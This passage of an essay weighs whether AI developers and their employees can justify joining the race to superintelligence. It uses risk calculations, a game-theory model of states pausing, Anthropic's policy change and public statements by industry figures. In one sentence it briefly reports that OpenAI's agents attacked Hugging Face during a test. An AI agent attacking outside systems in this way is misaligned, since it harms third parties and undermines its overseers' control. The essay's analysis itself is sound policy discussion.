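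Now suppose a careful company joins. Its example makes every developer's system a quarter less dangerous than it would have been in the same year, but the extra competition brings the launch forward by five years. The risk at launch is then 30% × 0.75 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 13.3%, which is higher than it would have been without the company.

| Launch brought forward by | Risk if systems become a quarter less dangerous | Risk if systems become half as dangerous |
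|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| 2 years | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 5 years | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| 8 years | 18.2% | 12.2% |

In the first case, joining lowers the total risk only if it brings the launch forward by less than about 2.7 years. In the second, the limit is 6.6 years. The careful company might also speed up safety research. If research removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the 13.3% would fall to 7.4%, and joining would be worthwhile.

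Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more power to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If, as he believes, even the best company's practices are woefully inadequate, the first race does not justify the second. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place.

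Amodei could say that the early acceleration did little harm. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but the acceleration also left governments less time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes legislators as very slow and worries that their first measures are at least a year behind the technology. When competition speeds up development, legislators fall further behind.

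### Judging one's own carefulness

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to take safety more seriously. If several companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one of them is right.

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the company can't easily discover that it is making things worse. Amodei thinks its record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Giving these up is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has lowered the total risk.

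Häggström accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Häggström can't know Amodei's motives, but the worry applies even if Amodei isn't unusually vain, because anyone who has spent years building a company will find it hard to conclude that it should not exist. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei himself fears that the money and power at stake will lead people to play down the risks, and he says the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

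Outside evaluators can help with part of this problem by checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules, and they don't stand to lose a company if they find that it doesn't. But they can't tell whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race by examining Anthropic alone, because that depends on the other companies too.

### An excuse or a justification

An act is justified if it was right in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person who did it is less to blame. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to save a child from a fire has a justification, while someone who does it while delirious with fever has an excuse. Other people should help the rescuer but may stop the delirious man. If competition gives developers only an excuse, governments may stop them without having to show that they are wicked.

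"We had no choice" is a weak excuse here, because a company that leaves the race loses money and influence, which is far less serious than a threat to someone's life. The better argument is that taking part makes everyone safer, which is a justification rather than an excuse.

"Others would have done it" is not enough to excuse someone. A hired killer is still a murderer even if he knows his client would have found someone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George is an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons. If he turns down a job developing them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse anyway, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. This doesn't show that George must refuse, though, since he could slow the work down by taking the job.

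Suppose the company that owns the dam will certainly raise the water, and a careful engineer replaces a careless one, cutting the chance of a flood from 10% to 5%. She can justify taking the job to every villager, because each is safer than they would be with the careless engineer. She would lose that justification if she could have stopped the work by warning the village, or if she had helped persuade the company to start it. Similarly, an AI company that has encouraged others to race can't justify its work by treating the race as something it had no part in.

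### Comparing risk with what rivals impose

A developer who accepts this reasoning may start to count only the risk that it adds to what its rivals already impose. Suppose five companies' systems share a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and any one of the systems would be enough to cause it. If one company withdraws, the risk is still 10%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds nothing, although together they are risking everybody's life. Excusing each company on that ground would be like excusing every member of a firing squad because the others' shots would have killed the prisoner anyway.

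A company can reasonably consider rivals' models when judging how much harm its own would add. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain dangerous advice, a second model that gives the same advice may do little extra harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 therefore lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it. But if every company lowers its standards to match its rivals', the least careful company in effect sets the standard for the whole industry.

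Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument from competition supports this. If Anthropic paused while it was level with a less careful company, that company would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose the influence that justified taking part. It is also better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it later. But if Anthropic and OpenAI were level and both followed this rule, neither would pause, even if both thought the next system was too dangerous. The old pledge might have ended that deadlock, or at least shown that Anthropic was different from its rivals.

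In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This doesn't restore the old pledge, because Anthropic could believe that safe superintelligence is possible in principle but that the company won't know how to build it before its next launch. The February change affects this situation, which may be the most dangerous one.

### When a state gains by pausing

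Governments face a similar choice, and Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask whether pausing can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, if the state that builds superintelligence raced, and no risk if it paused.

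Racing improves a state's chance of winning. The less uncertain the technology, the more racing helps, and the model measures this uncertainty by *σ*. If *σ* is 0.1 and the states are evenly matched, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. With *W* at 1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give each state these average payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
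|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paused. When *C* is 5, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do, so a moratorium can last if the states trust each other. When *C* is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races.

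More generally, let *s* be the chance that a racing state's superintelligence is safe, here 0.85, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state gains by pausing alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it gains by pausing against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

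For the evenly matched states in the table, these limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the technology is more uncertain, with *σ* at 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

A state that is ahead has more freedom to pause. If it would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it should pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. From there until *C* reaches about 3.6, only the leader should pause, because racing is the trailing state's best chance of catching up.

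The model simplifies the real choice in several ways, some of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. It has two players who decide once, and it treats each state as a single rational person, although politicians may care more about the next election. It also makes pausing unrealistically attractive, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. "Pausing" in the model is therefore closer to perfectly careful development than to a ban.

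In practice, what matters is how severe governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe it would be severe, citing the safety institutes founded by governments since 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He seems to think the United States is in the first row of the table.

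### If less scrupulous rivals win

A developer might accept all this and still reasonably fear what an unscrupulous winner would do. Amodei warns that a dictatorship with powerful AI could subjugate the democracies, and some people would accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to prevent that. A careful company that stopped alone might achieve little. Similarly, in the model, one state's pause lowers the total risk only from 15% to about 12%, because the other state will probably win.

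But winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues add that racing doesn't guarantee that the United States will win, and that the race could cause a war. Governments can't measure a rival's AI capabilities the way they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's superintelligence might also attack first, or let computers decide when to launch. Some analysts think countermeasures would protect the deterrent, but a frightened government might act before it knew whether they worked.

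Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and using the resulting lead to work on safety. In the model, a larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but gives the state behind it more reason to race. China's reaction to his September essay fits that worry. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Export controls may still be worthwhile, but they make it harder to build the trust that a joint pause needs.

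### What the argument demands of a sincere developer

If a company builds superintelligence only because others would do it more dangerously, it should want the race to end. The careful engineer at the dam would tell the villagers about the 5% risk and support a law to stop the work. A sincere developer would be open about the danger and support limits that bind itself as well as its rivals. It would go no faster than it had to. It could also promise to stop if its rivals verifiably stopped, and it would lose nothing by that promise if they refused.

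Amodei meets much of this standard. He has spoken openly about the risks for years, though he may understate them. In June 2026 he called for a law requiring outside experts to test the most powerful models and letting the government block or reverse a release. By November he wanted the law to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. OpenAI also says that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

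In his September essay, he asks for three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is good evidence that one company's example can improve another's behaviour.

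But the evaluators can only report what they find, and neither company promised to slow down alone. That is consistent with the argument from competition, since the other two steps need other people's agreement. It also means that Anthropic can sincerely call for the whole field to slow down while continuing at the same speed itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier appeal from Anthropic in June. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Others suspected that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company can best answer these critics by supporting a strict law even when that law would cost it money.

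Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. This would reduce misuse but would not prevent incidents before release, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### What employees should do

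The people who build these systems can make the same argument about themselves. If a researcher resigns, the company will hire someone else, perhaps someone who worries less. Alignment researchers have an especially good reason to stay, because their work may directly reduce the danger. Hubinger, for example, is Anthropic's head of alignment science, and the danger he warns of might well grow if he left.

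Employees can also press for change from inside. In July 2026, 1,224 people at the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories wanted the option to slow down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

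One argument for leaving is that safety work can also help a company build faster, by making its products more reliable and improving its reputation. A worried employee who stays may reassure the public that responsible people are in charge. High pay and friendships also make it hard for employees to judge their own usefulness, for the same reasons that a company finds it hard to judge its own. Someone who leaves can speak more freely, as Coxon did after resigning. Anthropic could presumably replace him as a researcher, but Alberto credits his resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

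Whether an employee should stay or leave depends on their work and their influence. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has a stronger case for staying than someone who makes them more capable, and someone colleagues listen to has a stronger case than someone they ignore. An employee who stays to reduce the risk should decide in advance what would make them leave, such as an order to hide a failed safety test, and tell a friend outside the company what they decided. Otherwise each new compromise may seem only slightly worse than the last.

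Employees are also much harder to replace all at once. OpenAI's board took Altman back in 2023 after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Employees could make the same threat over a launch they thought was too dangerous.
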